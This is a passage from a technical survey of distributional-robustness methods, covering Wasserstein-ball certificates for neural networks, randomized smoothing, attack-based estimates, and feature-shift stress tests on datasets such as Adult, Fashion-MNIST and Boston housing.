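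A projection that preserves ranks can still produce implausible people. Suppose the median length of credit history rises from five years to ten. In the exact projection, a 24-year-old with six years of history now has ten, and so has been borrowing since age 14. If the table lists debt, income and their ratio, changing only the ratio makes it inconsistent with the other two. Features with many ties are also a problem, because the data don't determine a unique copula.

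The restriction also rules out scenarios in which the dependence between features changes. In a recession, high debt and missed payments may start to occur together more often even if neither becomes more common, and conditions on single features cannot describe that change. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend studying such changes separately, so that an analyst can tell which effects come from the individual features and which from their dependence. Moving quantiles of several features jointly would first require choosing among several competing definitions of a multivariate quantile.

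## Bounds computed for trained neural networks

To find a neural network's worst case, an algorithm has to search around every data point for the input that maximizes the network's output minus a penalty for distance from that point. This penalized output usually has many local maxima, and gradient ascent moves to a nearby one. If a higher maximum lies elsewhere, the algorithm understates the worst case without any sign of the error.

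A computed bound is valid only if every approximation in it errs towards a worse result for the model. A valid bound can still be useless, such as a guarantee that accuracy will be at least 0 per cent, which is true of every classifier. Researchers call such a bound vacuous.

### Failed attacks and proved distances

A model isn't necessarily robust when attacks on it find no harmful input, though researchers often conclude that it is. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample, a function that misbehaves only on a very small set of inputs. If that set fills a millionth of the space, there is about a 99% chance that 10,000 random trials will all miss it. Attacks that follow gradients search better than random trials, but they also check only a few paths.

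A certified bound needs distances that are proven to be no longer than the true ones. The ten approved applicants in the earlier example lie between 0.1 and 3 from refusal, and a shift within a $W_2$ radius of 0.2 can turn at most 40.1 per cent of them into refusals. Suppose a network now makes the decisions and nobody knows the distances. An attack that finds refused inputs 20 per cent farther away than the nearest ones gives a worst case of 35.5 per cent, which is too low. A verifier, which is a program that proves facts about a network, might prove only that no refused input lies within 60 per cent of each true distance. Putting those shorter distances into the same formula gives 47.2 per cent, which is a certificate because the true worst case cannot exceed it.

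Any method that proves a safe distance for each image therefore also yields a bound for a Wasserstein ball. The bound is tighter when the proven distances are closer to the true ones.

### Computing a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant gives a bound that takes less computation, if its value can be proved. A network is a chain of layers, so the usual method bounds the constant of each layer and multiplies the results. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

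The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper bound, but it is often far too large because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For example, if the first layer of a network makes two copies of a number and the second subtracts one copy from the other, each layer has a constant of $\sqrt2$ and the product is 2, but the output is always zero. The problem gets worse with depth. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 1,024, so for a score between 0 and 1 the bound is vacuous at any radius above about 0.001.

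Verifiers do better by tracking the range of values that each unit can take. If a ReLU unit's input $s$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the verifier replaces the unit's kinked graph with a triangle:

$$t\ge0,\qquad t\ge s,\qquad t\le\tfrac12(s+1).$$

The unit's true output $t$ always lies in the triangle, so the largest network output over all the triangles can't be smaller than the true maximum. But at $s=0$ the triangle allows an output of 0.5 where the real unit gives 0, and such errors build up from layer to layer. The method takes little computation. Gokavarapu and colleagues calculate that four passes through a network with 50 inputs, 200 hidden units and 10 outputs, which has 12,000 weights, take about 48,000 multiplications and additions.

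An exact verifier has to consider two cases for each undecided unit, so thirty units can give more than a billion combinations. Practical verifiers prune most of these, but in the worst case the number left to check still grows exponentially with the number of undecided units.

Gokavarapu and colleagues also suggest computing a local Lipschitz constant by dividing the proved range of the output over a region by the radius of a ball inside the region. This doesn't work, because the result can be too small. For example, a function can climb by 0.04 over a distance of 0.001 and be flat everywhere else. Over a ball of radius 1, this method gives a constant of 0.04, but the slope on the climb is 40. Bounding the slope layer by layer, which they mention as a sharper alternative, avoids the error.

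### A penalty that leaves only one peak

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) gives a condition under which gradient ascent can't get stuck. The condition limits curvature, as does the one that makes gradient descent reliable for projections. If the slope of the loss changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and the penalty $\lambda\|y-x\|^2$ has $2\lambda>M$, the penalised loss has a single peak for each $x$. The dual formula then gives a valid certificate at every $W_2$ radius $r$, equal to $\lambda r^2$ plus the average height of these peaks.

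The condition restricts the radii at which the certificate is tight. For a loss that is close to linear, the best multiplier is about $G/(2r)$, where $G$ is the root-mean-square gradient. This exceeds $M/2$ only if $r<G/M$. With $G=0.05$ and $M=0.5$, the radius must be below 0.1. At larger radii the certificate still holds, but $\lambda$ can't fall to its best value and the bound grows with $r^2$. Training tends to lower $G$ by flattening the loss around the data, and a proved $M$ for a deep network is loose in the same way as a proved Lipschitz constant. ReLU networks have no finite $M$, so the method needs smooth units.

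The same calculation can also be used for training. At each step, the algorithm moves every example to increase the penalised loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the new positions. At a peak of the penalised loss, a small change in position has no first-order effect on its value, so this adjustment follows the gradient of the penalised worst case. Ordinary adversarial training works the same way but sets a fixed limit on how far each example can move. With a penalty, examples where the loss is steep move farther and the others barely move.

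Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi tried this on synthetic data and on small images of handwritten digits. For larger networks, people usually set the penalty by hand without proving that it exceeds $M/2$. Training may still improve the model, but the resulting number is an estimate of the worst case rather than a certificate.

### Adding noise to the inputs

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) certifies a model that randomly perturbs each image before classifying it. The certificate requires neither a smooth network nor a Lipschitz constant, but it applies to this randomised model, not to the original network.

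Let $\bar h(x,y)$ be the probability that the randomised model gives image $x$ its correct label $y$. For two images with the same label, these probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two clouds of perturbed images, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Let $\psi$ be an increasing, concave function such that images a distance $d$ apart have clouds at most $\psi(d)$ apart. Averaging over the cheapest coupling $\pi$ between $P$ and a distribution $Q$ in the $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ gives

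$$\big|\text{accuracy on }P-\text{accuracy on }Q\big|\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\psi(d)]\ \le\ \psi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]\big)\ \le\ \psi(r).$$

The middle step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average input. Every image keeps its label, as in other work on image classifiers.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the function is $\psi(r)=\operatorname{erf}\big(r/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$. The last column below assumes a randomised model that is 85 per cent accurate before any shift.

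| $W_1$ radius | Largest possible loss of accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1\sigma$ | 4.0 points | 81.0% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 19.7 points | 65.3% |
| $\sigma$ | 38.3 points | 46.7% |
| $2\sigma$ | 68.3 points | 16.7% |

The guarantee vanishes at a shift of about $2.9\sigma$. For small shifts, the noise in effect gives the model's accuracy a Lipschitz constant of $0.4/\sigma$ for any network. More noise makes the guarantee decay more slowly as the shift grows, but usually lowers the accuracy without any shift.

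Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with the 110-layer network ResNet-110. They describe a colour shift by a vector of three numbers. The shift $(1,-1,0)$ doubles the red intensities, halves the green ones, leaves the blue ones unchanged and rescales the image so that its highest intensity is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest vector that turns one into the other, or infinity if there isn't one. The ball therefore contains only recoloured versions of the original photographs. If one image in a thousand has also become blurry, the new population is infinitely far away and the certificate doesn't cover it.

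One version of their model has a certified accuracy of 87.1 per cent under colour shifts of any size. It randomly picks a single colour channel and rescales the image to a maximum intensity of 1, which cancels any brightening or dimming of that channel. The model's accuracy is therefore the same before and after the shift, and the certified accuracy is lower only because of sampling error. The model gets this guarantee by discarding most of the colour information. Similarly, randomly rotating the hues gives the same distribution of images whatever the original hues were, so the guarantee for hue shifts doesn't weaken as the shift grows.

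No such technique is available for changes in brightness and saturation. The noise for each is uniform over a range of width $a$, and an average shift of $r$ lowers accuracy by at most $r/a$. An average shift of a quarter of the range can therefore lower accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues plot certified accuracy beside the measured accuracy of networks that receive shifted images without extra noise. The certified accuracy is often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network. For small shifts, it is also fairly close to the measured accuracy of a network trained on noisy images, and for hue the two are almost equal. The certificates are therefore informative, but the comparison is not exact, because the measured networks are not the randomised model that the certificates cover and the measurements use random shifts rather than worst-case ones.

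The same theorem covers adversarial attacks if the noise is added to the pixels and the distance is Euclidean. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues simulated an attacker who alters only images that need a small change to be misclassified. The randomised model's certified accuracy was well above an undefended network's accuracy under this attack. However, the randomised model has to classify images under noise much larger than the shifts it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so Gaussian noise has a typical length of $\sqrt{3072}\,\sigma\approx55\sigma$, while a shift of length $\sigma$ can already lower accuracy by 38 points.

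The bound also applies in the other direction, from perturbed images to clean ones. Some people poison their photographs with small perturbations so that a network trained on them will fail on clean photographs. If the perturbations are small, the clean and poisoned populations are close, so a randomised model that does well on held-out poisoned images must do nearly as well on clean ones. In the experiment, with noise of 0.4, accuracy on the two sets was similar, though the noise lowered both substantially.

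Certification needs one noisy copy per image. With 100,000 samples and 99.9 per cent confidence, it took about 25 seconds.

### What attacks reveal about possible certificates

In 2023 Bai and colleagues used the first-order expansion to estimate how much accuracy large image classifiers lose when an attacker's budget limits the average change across images. They paired it with the attack described earlier, which changes images to increase the loss and then projects them back into the Wasserstein ball. The expansion can be applied to larger networks than certified methods can, but its estimates are not guaranteed bounds.

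Le and colleagues retested that attack and found that accuracy could be lowered much further. The earlier attack moves all of an image's weight to a single destination, so it can use budget on images that never cross the decision boundary. Their own attack moves each image towards each of the most likely wrong labels in up to 16 steps. When the image crosses the boundary, the attack repeatedly halves the last step to find a misclassified image as close as possible to the original. A linear program then allocates the budget to cause the most errors.

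The tests below use one ResNet-18 per data set. The ground metric is the largest change to any pixel value, and the radius is 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Data set | Accuracy without shift | $W_2$, attack of Bai and colleagues | $W_2$, attack of Le and colleagues | $W_\infty$, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 46.71% | 25.19% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 14.52% | 4.09% | 27.68% |
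| ImageNet | 52.92% | 15.26% | 2.65% | 25.26% |

Part of the improvement came from better use of the budget alone. On CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues kept the older search but widened it, refined the images it found and reallocated the budget, which lowered accuracy from 46.71 to 31.42 per cent. Their new search accounts for the rest of the improvement. Under $W_1$, the attacks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to zero.

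These attack figures are upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy, not certificates. No valid $W_2$ certificate for the CIFAR-10 network at this radius can guarantee more than 25.19 per cent accuracy, and the true worst case may be lower. Even a perfect certificate for the ImageNet network would be close to vacuous, because the network's worst-case accuracy is so low. Other networks did better under attack, and the $W_2$ figure averaged 17.71 per cent over four ImageNet models.

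Even this small radius allows many errors, because it limits only the average change across images. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed the model's prediction from right to wrong on 59.4 per cent of all images. The root-mean-square change to those images was therefore at most $8/\sqrt{0.594}\approx10.4$ steps on the usual 255-step scale, which most people would struggle to see.

### Bounding the loss instead of the errors

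Many methods bound an average loss such as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. Cross-entropy is smooth enough for gradients to be useful, whereas an error count jumps from 0 to 1. Le and colleagues prove that replacing the error count with cross-entropy can reverse a comparison between two classifiers, even if both worst cases are computed exactly.

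Suppose every image in a sample shows a cat and there are ten possible labels. Model A gives "cat" a probability of 0.11 and the other nine labels about 0.099 each, so it classifies every image correctly with a cross-entropy of $-\ln0.11\approx2.21$. Model B gives "cat" 0.49 and "dog" 0.51, so it misclassifies every image, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. Neither model's output depends on the image, so these are also their worst-case losses at every radius. An analyst who picks the model with the lower worst-case loss would therefore pick Model B.

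Their general theorem shows that the two rankings agree for every sample, radius and pair of classifiers only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each label. This is because any other loss distinguishes between some correct answers, distinguishes between some errors, or weighs errors on different labels differently. If the loss rewards confidence, for example, a model that is very confident on 99 images and wrong on one can have a lower loss than a model that is right on all 100 with low confidence. The example also works for a Wasserstein ball if the images are far enough apart.

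This also happens with trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues compared one ResNet-18 with eight other classifiers. At least one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack, whether the ball used $W_1$, $W_2$ or $W_\infty$. (These are attack results, so the exact worst cases might rank differently.)

A certificate on cross-entropy also bounds the error rate. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln2\approx0.693$, because the model gives the true label a probability of at most one half. The error rate is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.693. A certified loss of 0.2 guarantees an error rate of at most 28.9 per cent. If the certified loss is above 0.693, the bound on the error rate exceeds 100 per cent and is uninformative.

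### Concave certificates

A Lipschitz bound assumes that the steepest slope continues forever. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces this straight line with a curve that can level off. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest rise in the output that any data point can achieve by moving a distance of at most $t$, and let $C$ be the lowest concave function that lies on or above $\Delta(t^{1/p})$ at every $t$. Then

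$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[f]+C(r^p).$$

The proof uses the same inequality as the noise bound. Each move of length $d$ raises the output by at most $C(d^p)$, and the average of $C(d^p)$ over all moves is at most $C$ evaluated at the average of $d^p$.

The earlier bank score falls by 0.02 per point between ratios of 44 and 46 and is flat elsewhere. Its Lipschitz bound at a $W_1$ radius of 10 was 0.2. The concave certificate, applied to decreases in the score instead of increases, gives a bound of at most 0.04 because $C$ never exceeds the score's total change.

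The certificate also takes account of where the data are. Suppose every applicant has a ratio of 40. Nobody's score changes until they have moved 4 points, and it has fallen by the full 0.04 once they have moved 6. The lowest concave curve above the graph of this fall against distance moved rises in a straight line to 0.04 at 6 points. At a radius of 3, the certificate is therefore 0.02, while the Lipschitz bound is 0.06. Moving half of the applicants by 6 points lowers the average score by exactly 0.02.

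The certificate's weakness is that it applies $\Delta$, which describes the most vulnerable data point, to every point. If half of the applicants are at 20 instead, the certificate at a radius of 6 is 0.04, but the true worst case is about 0.025, since the applicants at 20 have to move 26 points for the full fall. The gap can be much larger for decisions. Among the ten applicants at varying distances from refusal, the closest is 0.1 away, so under $W_2$ the certificate reaches 100 per cent at a radius of 0.1, while the true worst case is 25.6 per cent.

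For a network, $\Delta$ is as hard to compute as the original worst case, so Chu bounds it layer by layer with concave curves and feeds each curve into the next. For a layer of 16 tanh units, whose outputs level off at $-1$ and 1, the curve is $8\tanh(t/8)$. An input change of 1 therefore changes the layer's output by at most 0.995, slightly less than the Lipschitz bound of 1. An input change of 10 changes it by at most 6.8, and no input change can move it by more than 8. Softmax and layer normalisation, two standard parts of language models, have similar curves. Linear layers, ReLU units and cross-entropy don't level off, so for a plain ReLU classifier the method returns the ordinary product of Lipschitz constants.

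Chu tested the certificate on a regression network with two layers of 16 tanh units. It predicted the travel time to Madrid's city centre from each of 1,000 points on the road network, using the point's coordinates as input. At radii up to 0.001, the certificate was well below the Lipschitz bound and steadier during training than the gradient estimate. Chu did not measure the actual worst case, so the test does not show whether the certificate is close to it.

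The choice of distance also affects the bound here. The ball allowed the true travel times to change as well as the coordinates, with each unit of time adding 0.0001 to the distance. A radius of 0.001 therefore allows every travel time to move by 10 units, which alone can raise the average absolute error by 10 without any change in the network's inputs.

### Labels that stay behind

All of these accuracy bounds attach each label to its data point and carry it along when the point moves. Gokavarapu and colleagues aim for covariate shift, where a moved point takes on the label typical of its new position. If the loss changes by at most $L_\ell$ per unit of output and the output by at most $L_f$ per unit of input, their bound is

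$$\text{loss on }Q\ \le\ \text{loss on }P+r\,L_\ell L_f$$

for every such $Q$ within $W_1$ distance $r$ of $P$.

A worked example has one feature between 0 and 1, a linear predictor $f(x)=wx+b$ and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, with labels $y$ of $-1$ or 1. The analyst has labelled data from the old population and unlabelled data from the new one. Sorting both samples and pairing them in order gives the distance $\hat r$, and the loss can rise by at most $\hat r|w|$. If the old inputs are 0.2 and 0.4, the new ones are 0.3 and 0.5, and $w=2$, then $\hat r=0.1$ and the loss can rise by at most $0.1\times2=0.2$.

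The example is correct as set up, because it specifies that the labels carry over from the old sample. The theorem for covariate shift is incorrect, because its proof compares the expected loss at two inputs but uses the same label distribution at both, which covariate shift doesn't guarantee. Suppose the true label is 1 above 0.5 and $-1$ below it, and the predictor always outputs 1. If every old input is 0.51 and every new input is 0.49, the loss rises from 0 to 2. The distance between the input distributions is 0.02 and the predictor's slope is zero, so the theorem's bound on the increase is zero.

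The bound can be fixed by adding a term. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the label probabilities change by at most $K$ in total variation per unit of distance, the loss can rise by at most $r(L_\ell L_f+K)$. But $K$ describes how the labels vary in the real world, so it can't be determined by analyzing the network, and it can be very large near a sharp boundary between classes.

Gokavarapu and colleagues also look at additive models, whose slopes are easy to bound because the models sum one function per feature. In their example, $f(x)=c+\alpha x_1+\beta(x_3^2-\tfrac13)$ with features between $-1$ and 1, the two parts have Lipschitz constants $|\alpha|$ and $2|\beta|$, which they add. But the larger constant alone is a valid bound, because their ground metric sums the feature differences, so moving one feature leaves less of the shift budget for moving the other. With $\alpha=1$ and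 $\beta=0.5$, the larger constant is 1, half the figure they give.

Neither example involves a trained network, and Gokavarapu and colleagues report no certified or measured accuracy.

### Larger models

Language models are far bigger than any of these networks, and the nearest thing to a certificate for them covers a much simpler relative. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Their model has a single layer of linear attention, and each task is a linear regression with $d$ weights. The Wasserstein ball contains distributions of tasks instead of inputs. For a $W_2$ radius $r$, $N$ examples in the prompt and attention heads of dimension $m$, they bound the worst-case loss by

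$$\text{loss without shift}+C_1\,r\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\,\frac{r^2}{\sqrt N}+O\Big(\frac1N\Big).$$

If the first penalty dominates, a model with heads four times as large tolerates shifts twice as large. The Lean proof checker has verified the key derivations, but the factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from an assumption about how the model's sensitivity falls with head size. Zhang and colleagues also start from the result that the trained model performs ridge regression, whose formula doesn't contain $m$. In their simulations, the tolerated radius grew as $m^{0.453}$, close to the predicted $m^{0.5}$.

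They then tested 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They flipped a share of the labels in the prompt and recorded the largest share at which accuracy stayed above 70 per cent. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, it was 0.60 for the 3-billion model and 0.57 for the 7-billion model. In another family, a model with 1.3 billion parameters tolerated a smaller share of flipped labels than one with 590 million.

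Flipping labels doesn't correspond to a Wasserstein ball, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a qualitative stress test. A tolerance of 0.6 is also a questionable success, because a model that still answers correctly when 60 per cent of the examples have the wrong label must be relying on what it had already learned about the task.

Chu compares an older bound on the extra complexity of adversarial training with a new one at the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Assuming a billion training samples, the older bound contains a factor of about 8.1, and the corresponding factor in the new bound is about 0.998. Both factors are multiplied by constants and weight norms that the comparison omits, so neither number bounds GPT-3's error. The new factor is $N^{-1/n}$ for $N$ samples in $n=12{,}288$ dimensions, so halving it would take $2^{12288}$ times as many samples.

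Of these networks, the largest with a useful certificate is still Kumar and colleagues' randomised ResNet-110, which has about 1.7 million parameters and a certified accuracy of 87.1 per cent. That certificate holds at any radius, but only for changes in the balance of red, green and blue. For general changes to the pixels, their method gives no useful guarantee beyond a radius of a few times $\sigma$.

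## Tests that shift one feature of real data and watch the predictions

Most models that score loan applicants or predict incomes have no useful certificate. Many are ensembles of decision trees, which have no finite Lipschitz constant because their output jumps at every split. Analysts can still test these models by keeping the trained model fixed, projecting the test data onto conditions that require increasingly large shifts, and plotting the predictions against the size of the shift.

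Bachoc and colleagues introduced a scale for these shifts, and Monteiro and Loubes also use it. A number $\tau$ between $-1$ and 1 sets the target mean of one feature. At $\tau=0$ nothing changes. The mean rises to the feature's 95 per cent quantile at $\tau=1$ and falls to its 5 per cent quantile at $\tau=-1$. Between these values, the mean moves in proportion to $\tau$ on each side of zero. Both teams plot 21 values of $\tau$ for each feature.

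The scale lets an analyst plot age and working hours on the same axis, but its endpoints represent large shifts. In the Adult data, US census records that both teams use, the average age is about 39, and one person in twenty is older than about 63. Setting $\tau=1$ for age therefore makes everyone about 24 years older. No radius limits these shifts, so even the nearest distribution with the required mean can be far from the original data.

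For a classifier, the analyst records the share of positive predictions and the share of predictions that changed. If 5 per cent of people gain a positive prediction and another 5 per cent lose theirs, the share of positive predictions stays the same even though 10 per cent of predictions changed. For a regression model, the analyst records the mean and variance of the predictions.

None of these figures measures a loss of accuracy, because nobody knows what the shifted people would earn. A changed prediction may well be right. If everyone had four more years of schooling, more people would presumably earn over $50,000, so a model whose predictions stayed the same would be more worrying than one whose predictions changed.

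### Incomes, clothes and house prices

The task in the Adult data is to predict from 14 attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Monteiro and Loubes tested four classifiers, including gradient boosting (an ensemble of trees) and naive Bayes. Education was the most influential feature overall, though capital gain mattered most for naive Bayes. The share of predicted high earners rose with average age and peaked around middle age. Shifting either age or education, up or down, changed nearly 10 per cent of the predicted labels.

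About a quarter of the people in the data are high earners, so a change in a tenth of all labels is substantial. But only a very large shift produced that change, and the result of a single scenario isn't a bound.

Monteiro and Loubes also tracked disparate impact, a fairness measure equal to the share of women who get a positive prediction divided by the share of men who do. Raising everyone's capital gains moved this ratio closer to 1, although the model was the same and the shift did not depend on gender. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to 10 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.4. If higher capital gains turn another 20 per cent of each group positive, the shares become 30 and 45 per cent and the ratio rises to 0.67, though the gap is still 15 percentage points. A company could therefore make a biased model look fairer by giving an auditor a shifted sample,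 a trick known as fairwashing.

Monteiro and Loubes trained a convolutional network with 390,410 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags. The network reached 91 per cent test accuracy. They then added the same offset to every pixel and clipped the result. Brightening changed almost 20 per cent of the predicted labels, while darkening had little effect. The black backgrounds may explain the difference. Clipping keeps them black when the image is darkened, but brightening turns them grey, and the training images had no grey backgrounds.

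Brightening a picture of a sandal doesn't change its correct label, so accuracy could be measured here, unlike with incomes. The published figures limit how far it can have fallen. The model started at 91 per cent accuracy, so a change in its predicted labels could correct at most 9 per cent of the images. If 20 per cent of the predicted labels changed, at least 11 per cent of the images went from right to wrong, and accuracy ended up between 71 and 89 per cent.

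The effect also differed between classes. As the images got brighter, the network labelled fewer of them as sandals or sneakers and more as ankle boots. Monteiro and Loubes write that brightening greatly improves the classification of bags, because the handle becomes clearer. But a network that labels more images as bags isn't necessarily better at recognising them. Each class makes up a tenth of the data, so if the network labels more than a tenth of the images as bags, some of those labels must be wrong.

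The regression test used the Boston housing data, which has 506 records, with a fifth held out for testing. Shifting the number of rooms or the percentage of lower-status residents clearly changed the average predicted price. Shifting the distance from employment centres hardly changed the average, but the predicted prices varied more when the shift moved houses closer.

### A fire extinguisher and a river

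Il Idrissi and colleagues shifted a quantile instead of a mean. Their first data set describes 15,390 trials of a device that uses sound waves to put out burning fuel. The six features include the type of fuel, the distance to the flame and the speed of the air from the loudspeakers. The fire went out in 49 per cent of the trials. A network with one layer of 100 units correctly predicted the outcome of 94.3 per cent of held-out trials.

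In the original data, the network predicts success in every trial with an airflow above 12.3 metres per second. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore focused on this region by moving the 0.8-quantile of airflow from 12 to values between 9.5 and 14.5. They kept the minimum, the maximum and the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.6 fixed, so the scenario mainly changes the 40 per cent of trials with the strongest airflow.

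Raising the quantile led the network to predict more successes, and larger shifts in either direction changed more predictions. A more informative plot of the individual trials showed that small changes in airflow were enough to flip predictions near 12 metres per second, but not between 7 and 10 or between 13 and 17. Some predictions below 5 also flipped after small changes. Il Idrissi and colleagues do not interpret these flips because the scenario targets the upper tail, and they recommend a separate test. That test seems worth running, since this scenario was designed to leave the lower tail almost unchanged.

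They also computed Shapley effects, which divide the variation in a model's output among its features, and found that the effects stayed much the same throughout the shift. This supports the ranking of features by importance. It is weaker evidence that the predictions are stable, because predictions near the boundary flipped even though the ranking didn't change.

The second case study is the river model from the earlier examples. The model is a formula for the year's highest water level, so it gives the true output for any shifted input and no labels are missing. Il Idrissi and colleagues widened the roughness range from 20–50 to 5–65 and made smaller changes to three other inputs. The mean, the standard deviation and the range containing the middle 95 per cent of water levels hardly changed, but the maximum rose steeply.

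The maximum rises because the height of the water above the downstream level is proportional to the coefficient raised to the power $-3/5$. Lowering the coefficient from 20 to 5 therefore multiplies the height by $4^{3/5}\approx2.3$. At a flow of 3,000 cubic metres per second, with the other inputs at their central values, the height rises from 5.2 to 12.0 metres. Few samples have a coefficient that low, so the other statistics stay almost the same. The number of such samples depends on the polynomial degree used for smoothing, so the maximum partly depends on that choice.

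Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation, or surrogate. Il Idrissi and colleagues trained a neural network surrogate on 500,000 samples with the original roughness range. It explained 99.5 per cent of the variance on held-out data. On the widened range it reproduced the mean, the standard deviation and the middle 95 per cent but missed almost all of the rise in the maximum. They conclude that nobody should use this surrogate to study rare floods. This is the most convincing result in either set of case studies, because they could check it against the true output and ordinary validation had not revealed the problem.

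### Reweighting the sample

The entropic projection of Bachoc and colleagues reweights the data points instead of moving them. To give $\Phi$ a mean of $t$, it multiplies the weight of point $x_i$ by

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\xi\Phi(x_i)}}{\frac1n\sum_{k}e^{\xi\Phi(x_k)}},$$

where the single number $\xi$ is chosen so that the weighted mean equals $t$. A positive $\xi$ favours points with a high $\Phi$.

For two applicants with debt ratios of 20 and 40, a target mean of 35 gives weights of one quarter and three quarters. The second weight is three times the first, so $e^{20\xi}=3$ and $\xi\approx0.055$. A target of 40 would put all the weight on the second applicant, which no finite $\xi$ can do, and no weights can produce a mean of 41. The Wasserstein projection can reach 41 because it changes the debt ratios themselves, for example to 31 and 51.

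The advantage of reweighting is that everyone keeps their true label. If the weights depend only on the inputs, the reweighted sample represents covariate shift exactly, because people with the same features are as likely as before to be high earners. The weighted error rate is therefore a proper estimate of the model's error after the shift, which the Wasserstein tests on the Adult data cannot provide. Using reweighting on the same data, Bachoc and colleagues found that the error rate rose when they raised average education or working hours, and that longer hours made the task hardest.

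Reweighting is also fast, because the model doesn't have to make any new predictions. On a laptop, computing 21 shifts for each of ten features took 86 seconds for a million data points. Analyzing 10,000 images for a digit classifier with 784 pixel features took about ten seconds. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining individual predictions, took 7 and 10 hours to produce averages for a single digit.

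Large shifts make the results noisy, however, because a few points carry most of the weight. If a feature has a normal distribution, moving its mean to the 95 per cent quantile makes estimates about as noisy as those from an unweighted sample one fifteenth the size. A test set of 6,400 people would then be equivalent to about 430, which is still usable, but a fifth of the Boston data, or 101 houses, would be equivalent to about seven.

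Il Idrissi and colleagues move the data because they want to test inputs outside the sample, and the river study is their best case. No sample has a roughness coefficient below 20, so reweighting the samples could not have revealed the surrogate's failure. Bachoc and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a learned rule is valid only for data similar to its training data and that artificially shifted points may be outliers from which we learn little about the rule. Both positions are reasonable. Invented inputs may be needed to learn what happens when conditions change, but they are of little use for studying how a model treats its usual population.

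### Both projections on one model

Monteiro and Loubes compared the two projections using XGBoost, a gradient-boosting model, and 9,769 test records from the Adult data. Under both projections, education was the most influential feature, and longer hours strongly increased the share of predicted high earners. But the effect of hours was larger with reweighting, and only the Wasserstein projection showed a peak around middle age. Monteiro and Loubes consider the peak more realistic and describe their method as more conservative.

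Reweighting also shifts features correlated with the one being tested, so its larger effect isn't necessarily an exaggeration. If people who work long hours also tend to have more education, giving them more weight raises the average education too. The Wasserstein projection adds to everyone's working hours and changes nothing else. When the features are jointly normal, reweighting to a new mean of $t$ for the first feature gives exactly the distribution described earlier for the Mahalanobis distance, in which correlated features move along with the first.

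Whether it is better to reweight the data or move it therefore depends on what causes the shift. If the bank opens a branch in a retirement town, it gains older customers with incomes and credit histories typical of their age, and reweighting describes the change well. If higher interest rates increase the debts of existing customers, moving the data is closer to what happens.

The evidence about the peak is also less clear than Monteiro and Loubes suggest. In Bachoc and colleagues' tests on the Adult data, which included an XGBoost model, the share of predicted high earners stopped rising with age at a $\tau$ of about 0.25. So reweighting can also show that the effect of age levels off. Comparing the predicted share of high earners in the reweighted sample with the actual share from the true labels would be a better check than intuition, but Monteiro and Loubes don't report this comparison.

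The two methods largely agree on the Boston data. Bachoc and colleagues reweighted the data and found that raising $\tau$ for the number of rooms from $-0.5$ to 0 increased the average predicted price by about $3,000, and raising it from 0 to 0.5 added another $6,800. Each of these steps lowered the average by a little over $5,000 when applied to the percentage of lower-status residents. The same two features stood out when Monteiro and Loubes moved the data.

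Monteiro and Loubes also computed average SHAP values for the XGBoost model, and these ranked marital status first. A count of how often each feature appears in the trees ranked age first. They argue that their own ranking is more reasonable for a whole population. But the features they report shifting are numerical and marital status is categorical, so their test had little chance of ranking it first.

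### Impossible people

Monteiro and Loubes acknowledge that their method creates individuals who are not in the data, but they argue that the projection keeps the new distribution from being an outlier. That argument concerns the population as a whole, and individual records can still be implausible. When the shift adds 24 years to everyone's age, a 20-year-old student becomes a 44-year-old with the same schooling, hours and marital status, and an 80-year-old becomes 104.

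Capital gains cause a more serious problem. Most people in the Adult data have none, so the 5 per cent quantile is zero. Lowering the mean to zero by translation gives nearly everyone a negative capital gain. Reweighting handles this case better, even though a target at the edge of the observed range falls outside Bachoc and colleagues' theorem. In the limit, it removes everyone who has a capital gain, leaving a believable population.

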